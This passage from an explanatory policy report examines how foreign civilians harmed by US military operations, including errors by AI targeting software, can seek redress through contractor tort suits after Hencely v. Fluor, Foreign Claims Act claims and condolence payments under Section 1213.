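Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, read Boyle as protecting a contractor only when the government directed the very thing the plaintiff complains about. The combatant-activities exception protects the military's decisions, so at most it displaces state law where the company's act was in effect "the military's own conduct or decision". The majority assumed, without deciding, that the exception could displace state law in those cases. Courts must now ask whether the government ordered or authorised what the contractor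 did. The army had ordered Fluor to hire Afghans, but on Hencely's account it had never allowed Fluor to leave Nayeb alone. Thomas also rejected the argument that the Constitution's grant of war powers by itself bars such suits. In 1804 the court had made a navy captain pay for seizing a neutral Danish ship, even though he was following orders.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, which Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined, would have barred the suit because only the federal government has power over war. His practical objections are stronger. Fluor has said it will blame the army for letting Nayeb onto the base, so a jury may judge a hiring policy that commanders adopted for strategic reasons. Officers may have to testify, and lawyers may demand sensitive files. And since nobody can sue the army, Fluor could have to pay all the compensation even if the army was partly at fault.

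Hencely's case has gone back to the lower courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) explains that the ruling also overrides the versions of battlefield preemption that other appeals courts had adopted, including the one in Saleh, and that Congress could restore the protection by statute. The ruling also makes the part of Koohi that protected the makers of Aegis look vulnerable. Lawyers for contractors disagree about how much has changed. In Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), Robert Wagman says the decision "does not change anything", while David Panzer sees a "new risk" for companies on the battlefield.

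### Four hypothetical cases

No court has yet applied these rules to targeting software, so the four cases below are hypothetical. In each, a company supplies the Pentagon with software that detects vehicles in drone video. The software marks a farmer's lorry as a rocket launcher, an officer approves the strike, and the farmer's family sues the company in an American court.

Suppose the Pentagon approved a specification telling the company to flag any lorry carrying long tubes, because its engineers wanted to avoid missing launchers. The company did so, and warned them that lorries loaded with irrigation pipe would also be flagged. A claim over this defect would almost certainly fail, because the officers knowingly accepted the false alarms and *Boyle* protects a supplier who builds what they chose. Formal approval alone would not be enough. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), an appeals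 court refused the defence to the designer of a submarine's diving chamber because navy officials had approved the drawings without really reviewing them. *Boyle* is also harder to apply to a trained detector than to a hatch built from drawings, because many of a detector's errors come from the examples the company trained it on, and a specification may not mention them.

Suppose the company told the Pentagon that its software could tell farm vehicles from military ones 95 percent of the time, although its own tests in similar terrain had shown 70 percent. The victims' claim here looks like the most promising of the four. The company hid a danger it knew about, so it fails Boyle's third condition, and nobody in the military ordered it to give a false figure. The Pentagon may also struggle to catch the error. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) cites a 2022 review by the Pentagon's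 technology-buying unit, which found that the department lacked the staff and tools to check whether AI suppliers followed its principles and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

The company would reply that accuracy depends on conditions. Toh and Ayoub cite press reports that Maven's target detection correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. An accuracy figure based on clear images can therefore be true but badly misleading about performance in winter. The company would have a better answer if the military had run its own tests, seen the lower figure and used the software anyway. In an appeal over replacement parts, Judge Newman considered whether the government approves a design defect by buying the product again after learning of it. If the Pentagon renewed a supplier's licence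 knowing the error rate, the supplier would argue that the Pentagon had approved the defect.

In the next hypothetical, the original software worked well, but during the war the company changed the model without military review, and the new version mistook pipes for rockets. This claim looks open too. If the contract did not cover the change, the family can compare the change to the air conditioner. If the contract let the company update the software as it saw fit, the company will say the military authorised the update. The family can answer that permission to update the software did not include permission to do it carelessly, just as the order to hire Afghans did not permit Fluor to leave them unsupervised.

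The way the Pentagon buys software may help the family. Toh and Ayoub report that it has bought licences for Palantir's Maven Smart System under rules for "commercial items", meaning products of a type the general public uses. A company that sells its software as an ordinary commercial product will find it harder to argue that officers chose its features. But the military also needs functions that few civilian customers want, such as handling classified data, so a court would have to work out whether a commercial feature or a military one caused the error.

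Last, suppose the company's manual warned against using the software on blurred images, and the operator did so anyway. The claim against the company is weakest here because the error was made by the military, which is immune. The family might still have an argument if the company knew that crews routinely ignored the warning, since tort law often holds manufacturers responsible for misuse they could have foreseen. Such misuse is easy to foresee because people under pressure tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, a tendency Toh and Ayoub describe as automation bias. They also note that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not specify how to divide responsibility between operators, commanders and developers.

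Even in the two promising cases, the company would argue that the harm came from an officer's decision to fire, and that decision does belong to the military. The family would reply that it was challenging only the software. The biggest uncertainty after Hencely is whether judges will accept the family's argument. Fluor was accused of negligently supervising workers on a base, whereas a trial over a strike could hardly avoid examining why the officer trusted the software. An autonomous weapon would weaken the company's argument because no officer approves the particular target, though a commander still decides to activate the weapon.

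### Obstacles for a foreign civilian

A foreign family can generally bring a state-law claim against an American company in federal court if more than $75,000 is at stake, or in the courts of the company's home state. A company based abroad is much harder to sue in the United States. Judges can also still dismiss a case under the political question doctrine. Many states allow only two or three years to file a wrongful-death suit, and the al-Rawi family waited almost a year just for a letter.

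The court must then decide whose law applies. Many states use the law of the place of injury, so a judge in South Carolina might have to apply Iraqi or Afghan law. Alito pointed out that Afghanistan's 1977 civil code deals with causation in a single sentence. Thomas replied that American courts have long decided cases under foreign law, and both sides in Hencely had relied on South Carolina law.

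Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The family has to show that the software made the error and that the officer would not have fired without it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in the campaign that began on 28 February, the day of the Minab school strike. Their statements do not establish that the software put the school on the target list. To find out, a family would need logs, model versions and test results.

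The government can withhold such material under the state secrets privilege, even when it is not a party to the case. It has not ruled out doing so in Hencely. The privilege can also hurt the company. CACI complained that the army's secrecy claims had left it defending itself "with both hands tied behind its back", but the Fourth Circuit did not accept that this made its trial unfair.

A 1958 statute, Public Law 85-804, lets the Pentagon offer contractors who take on unusually hazardous risks an indemnity, which is a promise to repay whatever a court orders them to pay. Panzer expects contractors to ask for indemnities more often after Hencely, and to raise their prices where they cannot get one. CACI tried to make the United States repay any judgment against it. The Fourth Circuit revived that claim in March, but the August reversal left nothing to repay.

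An indemnity ensures that the company can pay victims. But it also gives the government a financial reason to help the company win, and the government had already argued on the contractor's side in both Boyle and Hencely. A company could also use the indemnity as a defence by arguing that the damages would come from the Treasury, which Congress meant to protect.

### Suits over actual strikes

No victim appears to have sued an AI supplier over a strike. Victims have sued weapons makers, and besides the Aegis case the closest example comes from Yemen, where a coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bombed a wedding in October 2015 and a funeral in the capital a year later. *US defense companies sued by Yemenis over weapons used in civil war* (Air Force Times, 2023) reports that investigators traced the funeral bomb to its American manufacturers by the markings on a guidance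 fin, and cites a Human Rights Watch count of 140 dead. Faulty software would not leave marked fragments that investigators could trace to its supplier.

Seven Yemenis sued Raytheon, Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics and their chief executives, along with coalition and US officials, in *Ali v. Al-Nahyan*. They accused the companies of aiding war crimes and of ordinary torts. The federal judge in Washington dismissed the whole case for lack of jurisdiction, without reaching the companies' arguments on the merits. He wrote that the coalition's choice of targets was far outside a court's competence. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit had likewise refused to hear *Corrie v. Caterpillar*, a suit over bulldozers that Israel's army used to demolish Palestinian homes. One reason was that the US government had financed the bulldozer sales.

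### Would liability drive suppliers away?

The main argument for protecting suppliers from lawsuits is that the military needs them. The Boyle majority expected suppliers to refuse work or charge more if they could be sued. Retired officers told the justices in Hencely that a contractor who fears a lawsuit would weigh a commander's needs against what a jury might decide years later. Alex Sarria, a contractors' lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Law, says contractors are asked to help with almost everything "but not always told how". Under Hencely, the company bears the risk wherever the military hasn't specified how to do the work. A software firm that earns most of its money from civilian customers could decline such work.

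In reply, Thomas pointed out that the Pentagon had told contractors in 2008 not to expect the government's immunity to cover their own negligence. Companies kept taking the work, and Palantir and Anduril, a maker of autonomous drones, have since increased their defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors, according to Toh and Ayoub. This is limited evidence that liability wouldn't drive companies away, because for most of those years battlefield preemption protected contractors in several parts of the country. The argument about prices is stronger. If liability makes software more expensive, the Pentagon pays for the expected harm when it buys the product, whereas victims bear that cost now.

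The fear of losing suppliers is most reasonable for a company that builds exactly what officers ordered, but Boyle already protects that company. It is hard to see why the military would want to keep a supplier that overstates its system's accuracy, since soldiers rely on the same figure. Suppliers can also protect themselves more cheaply than by leaving the market if they have the military review and approve each specification and update in writing. That would block more claims, but it would also create a record of who accepted which error rate.

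## What does the US foreign claims process pay for?

A foreign family that cannot sue the US government or its contractors can still ask the US armed forces for money. The Foreign Claims Act lets military officers settle claims for deaths, injuries and property damage that US forces cause abroad. The Act bars payment for almost any harm from combat, so it would not have helped Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's family.

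The US foreign claims process began with road accidents. During the First World War, the United States shipped more than 100,000 motor vehicles to Europe, and soldiers drove them on roads built for horses. General John Pershing, who commanded the American forces in France, pressed Congress to let the army compensate injured civilians, and Congress agreed in 1918. *Form and Substance in the Law of Counterinsurgency Damages* (Witt, 2008) reports that the army received 51,745 claims by the end of the war and paid 38,299 of them. Congress passed the broader Foreign Claims Act less than a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The text now in the U.S. Code gives the act's purpose as "to promote and to maintain friendly relations".

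### From filing to payment

Anyone who lives in a foreign country can claim, as can foreign businesses and town councils, but insurers cannot. Citizens of a country at war with the United States can claim only if a claims commission or the local commander decides that they are friendly. The deadline is two years.

The process covers only claims arising from the military's noncombat activities or from a negligent or wrongful act by a service member or civilian employee, including off-duty crimes. Private security contractors are not employees under the Foreign Claims Act, and Human Rights Watch (2007) urged the government to start paying for deaths contractors caused.

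A commission of one or three members, usually officers with legal training, investigates the claim. Under the army's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the law and custom of the country where the harm occurred determine which losses count and which relatives can receive money. The commission can pay damages for a family's grief where local law allows them. It deducts insurance payments and does not pay punitive damages or legal costs. Payments often include lost earnings, so the payment for a death is usually smaller in a poor country than in a rich one.

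Larger payments need approval from higher up:

| Who decides | Highest payment |
|---|---|
| One member who is not a lawyer | $5,000 |
| One military lawyer or claims attorney | $15,000 |
| Three-member commission | $50,000 |
| Head of the Army Claims Service | $100,000 |
| Secretary of the Army, or a delegate | No fixed limit, but the Treasury pays the part above $100,000 |

A commission that plans to refuse a claim, or to pay less than the claimant asked, must normally explain why in writing and allow 30 days for a request to reconsider. A claimant who accepts an offer signs a settlement and gives up any further claim over the incident.

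Courts do not review the military's decisions on claims. The Foreign Claims Act allows the military to set up commissions and pay claims but does not require it to do either. In *Aaskov v. Aldridge* (1988), a federal judge held that the government did not have to create a commission for claims over a US military aircraft that had crashed in Greenland. The army can also reject any claim if paying it is "not in the best interest of the United States".

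Civilians also have to know that the process exists. In Iraq, soldiers sometimes handed out claims cards after a shooting. The Intercept (2021) reported that most civilians do not know where to file a claim where there are no troops on the ground, and that a Pentagon web page for reporting civilian casualties did not mention compensation.

A separate route applies in countries that have an agreement with the United States on the legal status of its forces, such as NATO members, Japan and South Korea. The host government generally handles the claim, and the United States reimburses an agreed share. This route has its own combat exclusion, under another section of the U.S. Code.

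### Where combat begins

The Foreign Claims Act's combat exclusion bars claims that result "directly or indirectly" from an act of US forces in combat. Witt points out that "indirectly", taken literally, could cover everything an army does in a war zone. The U.S. Army interprets the exclusion more narrowly in its 2008 claims handbook. Combat includes attacking or resisting an enemy and preparing for immediate combat, but often excludes training and running bases away from the fighting.

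Congress has also added one exception. In 1965, during the Vietnam War, a military aircraft crashed into a village after a mechanical failure. Army lawyers concluded that they could not pay the victims because the aircraft had been on a combat mission. Since 1968 the Act has allowed payment for an accident or malfunction involving a US military aircraft or its weapons while the aircraft is preparing for, flying to or returning from a combat mission.

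A road accident is the easiest case to compensate. In July 2005 a Bradley armoured vehicle hit a car in Al Muqdadiyah, Iraq, and killed the driver. His nephew asked for $15,000, and the army paid $5,000 for the death and $2,000 for the car.

The outcomes of claims over checkpoint shootings are much less predictable. A soldier who fires at an approaching car may have believed that the driver was a suicide bomber. Jonathan Tracy, a former army lawyer who handled claims in Baghdad, recalled that officers were supposed to treat a shooting as combat if the soldiers had perceived a threat and reacted to it. Under that test, a shooting counts as combat even if the driver was harmless. Other commissions paid if the soldiers had been negligent. Early in the occupation, critics in Iraq complained that claimants could not tell what counted as combat because the military kept its rules of engagement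 secret, according to Scoop's *Iraq Civilian Claims Process as ''Kafkaesque''*.

An air strike counts as combat under any interpretation, even if the crew hits the wrong person. In February 2006, a US helicopter killed a man who was fishing on the Tigris, and soldiers then failed to secure his boat. The army paid his family $3,500 for the boat and fishing equipment and nothing for his death.

### What the released files show

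Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation. In June 2006 it asked the Pentagon for its records on the killing of civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan since January 2005. In 2007 it published 496 files, 479 of them from Iraq, and said it believed the Pentagon was withholding others. The files mostly concern deaths rather than injuries or damaged property because the ACLU had asked for records on killings.

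The Campaign for Innocent Victims in Conflict, an advocacy group, studied these files with Tracy's help. Using its figures, Witt counts about 490 claims, of which the army denied 404 and paid 86. The army cited the combat exclusion in 233 of the denials, and only 70 of those families then received a condolence payment, a smaller payment that the army had no legal duty to make. The ACLU counts 198 combat denials and 164 incidents that led to payment, about half of which were condolence payments. On either count, about one family in six received compensation under the Act.

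The average award for a death was just over $4,200. The highest was $11,000 for each of three children who died when a tank accidentally fired a shell into a house north of Baghdad. In Tikrit, a Bradley fighting vehicle smashed through the wall of a home and killed a child. The parents asked for $5,000, and the commission gave them $2,400 without explaining the reduction.

These proportions do not hold for the whole system. *Military Operations* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon had paid about $26 million to settle roughly 21,450 claims in the two countries between the 2003 and 2006 fiscal years, according to the blog The Iraq Insider (2007). That is about $1,200 a claim, so many of the claims were probably for damaged cars, crops or buildings. The ACLU's files do not show how often the army refused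 claims for property damage.

Missing evidence was another common reason for denial. Commissions checked each claim against the military's database of significant events, and the ACLU found that they generally refused compensation if the incident was not in the database, even when eyewitnesses supported the family. A claim could therefore depend on whether the unit that fired had reported the shooting. The army denied other claims because its database listed the dead men as insurgents, or because it blamed the driver.

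A second set of more than 800 claims became public in 2010, after a lawsuit described in the ACLU's *Newly Released Documents Reveal Details Of Civilian Casualty Claims*. The case summaries in the ACLU's *Documents received from the Department of the Army* (2010) show that commissions treated similar incidents differently. In November 2005, a car near Abu Ghraib pulled over to let a US convoy pass, and the convoy opened fire and killed two brothers. Their sister received $5,000. Three months earlier, a convoy came up behind a car on a highway in Tikrit and fired, killing two men and injuring a third. The army denied that claim on the grounds that the shooting was combat.

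Claims over warning shots that hit people were split in the same way. A father received $3,500 for his son because a commission found that soldiers had placed their warning shots negligently, though it also held the son partly to blame. In another case, a warning shot passed through a car's bonnet and hit the driver in the neck. A commission classed his death as combat, and his widow received nothing.

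Recorded US payments for civilians killed by accidental mortar fire differ from case to case. The Intercept describes a 2006 case in which soldiers accidentally killed three children with mortars, and the military paid a relative $35,000 because the firing had nothing to do with combat. On December 31, 2006, a mortar platoon that was adjusting its aim hit a house in Iraq, killing a boy and injuring his sister. The released records show only a $5,000 condolence payment.

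Short summaries leave out facts that may explain some of these differences, such as a recent attack on the same road, but omitted facts cannot explain every reversal. After a US vehicle killed an Iraqi man on Christmas Day 2005, a commission denied his family's claim for lack of evidence. Two months later, a different commission granted it, apparently without any new evidence. Tracy concluded that the military seemed to apply the combat exclusion arbitrarily.

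### How would an autonomous system's error be classed?

The Act does not distinguish between human and machine errors, so payment would depend on what the system was doing when it failed. Suppose the army uses the same faulty navigation software in several kinds of drone.

If a cargo drone carrying spare parts between bases crashes into a house, the army can probably pay. Moving supplies is a noncombat activity, and the Act covers harm incident to such activities even if nobody was negligent. This helps the family because there may be no soldier to blame for a software fault. If the fault brings down an armed drone on its way to a strike, the 1968 exception should allow payment. But if a fault sends a missile into the wrong house during the strike itself, the exception does not apply and the family gets nothing. The exception also covers only aircraft, so an armed ground robot that runs over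 a child on its way to a firefight might fall under the exclusion, as preparation for immediate combat.

Compensation is harder to get for misidentification than for a crash. If targeting software mistakes the farmer's lorry for a rocket launcher, the farmer's family could argue that there was no combat because there was no enemy, but claims officers in Iraq rejected that argument whenever they accepted that soldiers had perceived a threat. An autonomous weapon has no soldier whose perception a commission could examine, so the commission would probably ask instead whether a commander had sent the weapon to fight, and the family would still lose.

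The case is less clear for a drone that circles for hours before attacking, because a commission would have to decide when it stopped "going to" its mission. The family would also have to show an accident or malfunction. If the developers expected the software to misidentify one lorry in twenty, the army could argue that the system worked as designed.

The family might instead trace the death to something that was not combat, such as a careless software update months earlier. Commissioners seem to have reasoned this way once. In May 2006 an American lorry lost its brakes on the road from Bagram and crashed in Kabul. A riot followed, and American bullets killed at least six people. Although soldiers firing on rioters looks like combat, the army paid six families under the Act. Witt thinks the commissioners deliberately treated the deaths as a result of the crash so that they could pay. But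 the United States had strong reasons to calm people in the Afghan capital after the riot. Another commission could refuse because the Act also bars claims that result "indirectly" from combat, and the family could not appeal to a court.

### Why exclude combat?

The Pentagon's 2020 *Interim Regulations for Condolence or Sympathy Payments to Friendly Civilians* justify the combat exclusion mainly by the rule that a state generally owes nothing for harm from lawful attacks. The regulations also forbid commanders to use condolence payments to get around the exclusion.

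The exclusion covers all attacks, though this reason applies only to lawful ones. The exclusion bars a family whose relative died because of a careless misidentification as well as one whose relative died in a proportionate strike on a real target, and the commission does not have to determine which kind of attack occurred.

A better argument for excluding combat claims is that they would be hard to process. A battle in a city could produce thousands of claims, many from places that investigators cannot safely visit. The army struggled to process claims in Vietnam even without most combat claims, and delays led to a riot at a base in Da Nang in 1970. But this difficulty supports a larger claims staff or a limit on payments at least as well as it supports paying nothing.

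Military lawyers who had to apply the exclusion have been some of its strongest critics. Those in Vietnam found it a "constant problem" and often worked around it. The United States has still paid for combat damage after some conflicts. The State Department set up a special programme to do so after the 1983 invasion of Grenada, and the United States gave Panama's government money for the same purpose after the 1989 invasion.

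*Coping with Combat Claims* (Walerstein 2009) proposes a single permanent system for combat and noncombat claims. *Responsibility to Pay* (Tracy 2007) goes further, arguing that a state that chooses to go to war should have a legal duty to compensate victims' families. Witt more modestly suggests tables like those car insurers use, with standard outcomes for common events such as checkpoint shootings, though he doubts they would settle the matter. Fixed rules make it harder for commanders to spend money where it will win support, but without them similar families get different answers, which Iraqis noticed and resented.

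The difficulty comes from the Act's purpose. If the military pays to keep friendly relations, the strength of a family's claim is only one consideration. Commanders have less reason to pay after an air strike where they have no troops to protect and no local support to win.

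## How do condolence payments work, and how much has been paid?

A family whose claim fails because of the combat exclusion can still receive a condolence payment if a US commander chooses to offer one. Officers in Iraq and Afghanistan made thousands of these payments, most of them for a few thousand dollars or less. In December 2019 Congress passed a statute specifically for these payments, allowing up to $3 million a year. The Pentagon has reported three payments since then.

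### Solatia

The military's customary form of payment is the solatium (plural solatia), a token sum that soldiers give to a victim or a bereaved family because local custom calls for it. The unit pays from its operating budget and admits no fault. *The costs of war* (Gregory, 2019) describes how the American ambassador to Somalia authorised solatia during the US intervention of the early 1990s so that troops could express personal sympathy.

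Solatia depend on custom, so the military has to judge what the custom is. Units in Iraq began paying them in June 2003. In Afghanistan, officials decided that such payments would be culturally inappropriate, so for the first four years of the war Afghans harmed in combat could get nothing from the US military. After the policy changed in October 2005, units in Afghanistan had to pay solatia within 48 hours of an incident, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). They could give up to 100,000 afghani (about $2,340) for a death, 20,000 ($470) for a serious injury and 10,000 ($240) for a lesser injury or damaged property.

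### Cash from commanders' funds

Most of the money came from a different fund, the Commander's Emergency Response Program, which paid for small local projects such as wells and clinics. The military first financed it partly with assets seized from Saddam Hussein's government. Condolence payments became a permitted use of the fund in Iraq in March 2004 and in Afghanistan in November 2005. Officers no longer had to show that local custom called for a payment.

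According to GAO, a family seeking a condolence payment started the same way as for a claim under the Foreign Claims Act. If a military lawyer found that the claim was barred because of combat, the lawyer could recommend a condolence payment to the commander, who made the decision. Lawyers often asked trusted Iraqi lawyers and interpreters about local prices before making a recommendation. Soldiers usually handed over the cash at a military office for civilians or during a visit to the family, and occasionally on the spot.

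No rule required commanders to make condolence payments. In September 2004 the limits in Iraq were $2,500 for a death, $1,000 for a serious injury and $500 for damaged property. Two months later the command raised the limits for injury and property damage to $2,500 as well, so a family that lost two members and a car in one shooting could receive $7,500. From April 2006 a general could approve up to $10,000 in exceptional cases.

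The Pentagon reported more than $29 million in condolence payments and $1.9 million in solatia in the two countries from fiscal year 2003 to 2006. The larger figure includes repairs to battle damage, because units recorded damaged property as either condolence payments or battle damage repairs. Spending in Iraq fell by two-thirds, from $21.5 million in 2005 to $7.3 million in 2006. Officers suggested to the auditors that the drop was due to fewer offensives and Iraqi forces taking over, but the Pentagon had not analysed it. The Pentagon also did not count the requests it refused, so nobody can work out what share of families received money.

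Gregory puts the total for both wars at more than $50 million. In Afghanistan, payments peaked in fiscal year 2011 at 557, worth $1.3 million, and fell to 89, worth about $174,000, three years later, according to records published by The Intercept (2015).

Payments for similar losses varied widely. The average payment for an Afghan civilian's death between 2011 and 2013 was $3,426, but one man received $145.90 for his son. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group, reviewed 1,630 Afghan payments and found that amounts differed by sex and province. In 2013, a man in Helmand received $972.76 for his wife, while a woman there received $2,483.11 for her husband. In 2012, families received $5,000 for a son in Uruzgan and $238.41 for a son in Kandahar.

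Differences in need and shortages of money can explain some of the lower payments, but hardly one of $145.90. Tracy, the former claims lawyer, told Gregory that he had too little money to pay everyone the maximum, so he gave more to a widow with children than to a widower who could still work. Some battalions in Afghanistan could hold only $25,000 at a time, and their lawyers sometimes sent families away or offered less than the rules allowed.

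### When the war moved to the air

In 2014 the United States began bombing Islamic State in Iraq and Syria with few troops on the ground. Congress extended the authority for condolence payments to cover Iraq in 2016, Syria in 2017, and Somalia, Libya and Yemen by 2018, according to Stars and Stripes' *Democratic lawmakers slam Pentagon over its annual civilian casualty report* (2021). But the payments almost stopped. Just Security found news reports of at least one payment in Iraq in 2016 and two offers in 2017. The Pentagon told Congress that its forces no longer had widespread daily contact with residents, Scripps News reported.

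Having no troops on the ground is a real obstacle to delivering cash, but Amnesty International did reach survivors. It interviewed more than 100 witnesses and survivors of the 2017 battle for Raqqa, Syria, and none had heard from the US government, according to Defense One's *Why Isn’t the US Compensating Families Torn Apart By Its Air Strikes?* (2020). One interviewee, Rasha Badran, had lost 39 relatives. Luke Hartig, a counterterrorism official in the Obama White House, accepted that troops on the ground make payment easier. But he told The Intercept, for *The Pentagon Has a New Process for Paying for Civilian Deaths*, that he did not "totally buy that rationale" for paying nobody where there are none.

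### Section 1213 and its rules

Section 1213 of the National Defense Authorization Act for the 2020 fiscal year is now the only authority for ex gratia payments for harm that US forces cause by using force, so solatia are available only for other kinds of harm, such as accidents. The law capped payments at $3 million a year and originally ran to the end of 2022 (Nuhanovic Foundation, *US National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020*, 2023). Congress has since amended it, and it remains in force.

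The Pentagon issued interim regulations in June 2020 and planned to replace them by February 2022, but commanders were still relying on them when the Pentagon reported on 2025. The interim regulations require a payment to pass the following steps.

**Discretion.** The head of a regional command, such as Central Command for the Middle East, decides whether to offer money and can delegate the decision. A family can ask for payment, but the regulations provide no formal way to apply or appeal. The commander considers the severity of the harm, the mission's objectives, local prices and customs, and whether an American can safely meet the family. The main goal of the payments is to win and keep the support of people living where US forces operate. The regulations therefore anticipate few payments in conventional combat and more in counterinsurgency, where soldiers meet residents every day.

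**Cause.** US forces, their coalition or a military group supporting them must have caused the harm during their own operation. Harm from enemy fire does not qualify. The commander can still pay if the enemy put the civilians in danger, for instance by using them as human shields. The commander cannot pay for harm to anyone who took part in the fighting or accepted the risks of supporting a military operation. The commander must document the facts, for instance with an activity report or a civilian harm assessment, so a family whose account the military has never accepted has little chance of payment.

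The recipient of a condolence payment must be "friendly to the United States", which the commander judges in good faith from intelligence and what troops in the area know. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International objected in The Intercept that the law of war does not distinguish between friendly and unfriendly civilians. The test has a precedent in the Foreign Claims Act, which also excludes unfriendly claimants.

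People cannot receive a payment if they live where the population "as a whole" is in armed conflict or at war with the United States. A Defense One contributor objected that this treats every resident as a fighter. A commander must also refuse payment if the risk is too great that the money would fund attacks, including through extortion or "unofficial taxation" by an armed group. This rule could exclude almost everyone in a city that such a group governs.

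Before approving an offer, the commander must ask a lawyer whether the facts justify it and whether the Foreign Claims Act would cover the harm instead. If the Act would cover it, the commander cannot use Section 1213.

The offer should normally come within 90 days, because expressions of sympathy lose meaning with delay. Central Command's letter to Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's family took almost a year.

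An authorised commander can approve up to $5,000 for each person who was killed or injured or whose property was damaged. The head of a joint task force or a similar command can approve up to $15,000 if the regional commander has delegated that power. The regional commander or a designee must approve larger sums. Nobody may split a payment to avoid these limits. Where cash would offend, the military can offer a gift worth up to $415.

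The person delivering the money must explain that it is offered as an expression of sympathy "rather than as a means of compensation or reparation". The military records each approved offer, even if the family refuses it. It does not have to record a commander's decision not to pay, but a regional command that has a budget and makes no offers in a quarter must explain why in general terms.

### Payments since 2019

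The Pentagon's first report on ex gratia payments covered 2019, the last year before Section 1213 took effect. A Defense One contributor found that only 71 of the 611 payments were for deaths or injuries caused by US forces. More than 200 were "hero payments" to Afghans hurt while helping US forces, or to their survivors. According to The Intercept, the 71 payments ranged from $169 to $35,000. All but six went to people in Afghanistan, where the military acknowledged killing 132 civilians that year.

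Three later figures come from Just Security's *For Another Year, DoD Fails to Make Condolence Payments* (2024), and the rest of the table comes from the Pentagon's annual casualty reports and from Stars and Stripes.

| Year | Authorised under Section 1213 | Payments reported | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Not yet in force | 611, worth $1,644,116 | 71 for death or injury, 336 for property, the rest "hero payments" |
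| 2020 | $3 million | 0 | The money went back to the Treasury |
| 2021 | $3 million | 1 | |
| 2022 | $3 million | 0 | |
| 2023 | $3 million | 2 | No amounts or recipients given |
| 2024 | $3 million | None listed | Two cases "under consideration" |
| 2025 | $3 million | None listed | Payment "not appropriate" for three strikes in Yemen |

The low numbers partly reflect the end of the war in Afghanistan, where nearly all the earlier payments had gone. But the decline began in 2020, when US troops were still there and the Pentagon acknowledged killing 20 Afghan civilians. Asked why nobody had been paid, a spokesman told Stars and Stripes that "numerous factors" can affect a commander's decision.

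In its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2023, the Pentagon promised commanders a wider choice of responses, including medical care, repairs, the removal of unexploded bombs and local memorials. The 2024 report announced no major new policy on civilian harm but described the few cases that reached or neared a decision.

In December 2023 a US air strike near al-Hillah, in Iraq, killed two men and injured a third. The military asked a charity to help it offer their families money, but each family replied that it wanted no further contact. The report also lists al-Rawi's death and states that a payment was under consideration. His family has still not been paid, and the Pentagon did not mention the case in its report for 2025.

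The other case under consideration involved an accident at a US weapons range in Syria that killed one child and injured two others in February 2024. The report attributes the accident to the way the range operated, not to combat. That makes Section 1213 an odd choice, because running a range looks like a noncombat activity and the Foreign Claims Act allows much larger awards.

The report for 2025 covers the US bombing campaign against the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen. The Pentagon concluded that three strikes in April had probably killed or injured 396 civilians, most of them at the port of Ras Isa. For each strike, the report states in the same words that the military had determined a payment "to not be appropriate", without giving a reason. Judging by the regulations, the reason may have been that US forces had no local population to win over, or that the Houthis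 might have taken a share of the money. Cost cannot have been the obstacle, since paying $5,000 for every person killed or injured would have come to $1.98 million, about two-thirds of the annual ceiling.

### Kunduz and Kabul

The best-known payments followed the attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz on 3 October 2015. The crew of an American gunship fired 211 shells at the hospital, mistaking it for a Taliban-held building 400 metres away. Staff phoned the international force's headquarters during the attack, but a fault prevented officers there from contacting the crew directly.

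Gregory reports more than 170 condolence payments, of $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each serious injury. Even if every payment had been $6,000, the total would have been only about $1 million. The United States also offered $5.7 million to help rebuild the hospital, President Obama apologised by phone to the head of the organisation, and the military disciplined 16 people. Families got money within months, and the public got an apology and an account of what had gone wrong. But the survivors had no say in the amount, and no court decided whether the attack was lawful.

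The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family. The Pentagon first defended the strike, but after journalists reconstructed Ahmadi's day, it admitted on 17 September that the strike had been a mistake. In October it offered the family condolence payments but did not announce an amount, and it promised to help relatives who wanted to move to the United States. An air force review found errors but no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

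The offer came about six weeks after the strike, within the normal 90 days. Delivering the money was harder, because the last American troops had left Afghanistan the day after the strike and the Taliban governed the city. The regulations direct commanders to weigh both problems. At the basic limit, payments for ten deaths would total $50,000. The offer of resettlement, which Section 1213 does not cover, was probably worth more to people living under the Taliban. It is unclear how much the family received. The Pentagon has reported only three payments since the strike, and it did not say who received the two made in 2023.

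Publicity seems to have mattered in both cases. Obama's apology and the offer to Ahmadi's relatives followed worldwide coverage, but most families who lose relatives in a strike have no reporter investigating what happened.

### Do payments reduce violence?

Commanders have a practical reason to pay. In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro found that insurgent attacks in Iraq between 2004 and 2009 rose after coalition forces killed civilians. Attacks fell after insurgents killed civilians, except in Sunni areas, where the insurgency had the most support.

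Silverman (2020), in *Too Late to Apologize?*, examined whether compensation could limit the damage by matching 4,046 condolence payments that coalition forces made in Iraq between 2004 and 2008 with local data on civilian harm and insurgent violence. Payments were followed by significantly less violence, whether the coalition gave cash or help in kind. Silverman's explanation is that people drew conclusions about the soldiers' intentions from the payments, so neighbours who had assumed that soldiers did not care whom they killed had reason to reconsider.

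Commanders chose which families to pay, and they may have paid more often where the streets were already calm enough for a visit, or where they also treated residents better in other ways. A drop in attacks could therefore have causes other than the payments. The timing is uncertain too. GAO auditors learned that the Pentagon had stopped reporting payment dates to Congress because some units gave the day they paid and others the day they processed the paperwork. If the study's records have the same flaw, it is harder to tell whether the payment or the calm came first.

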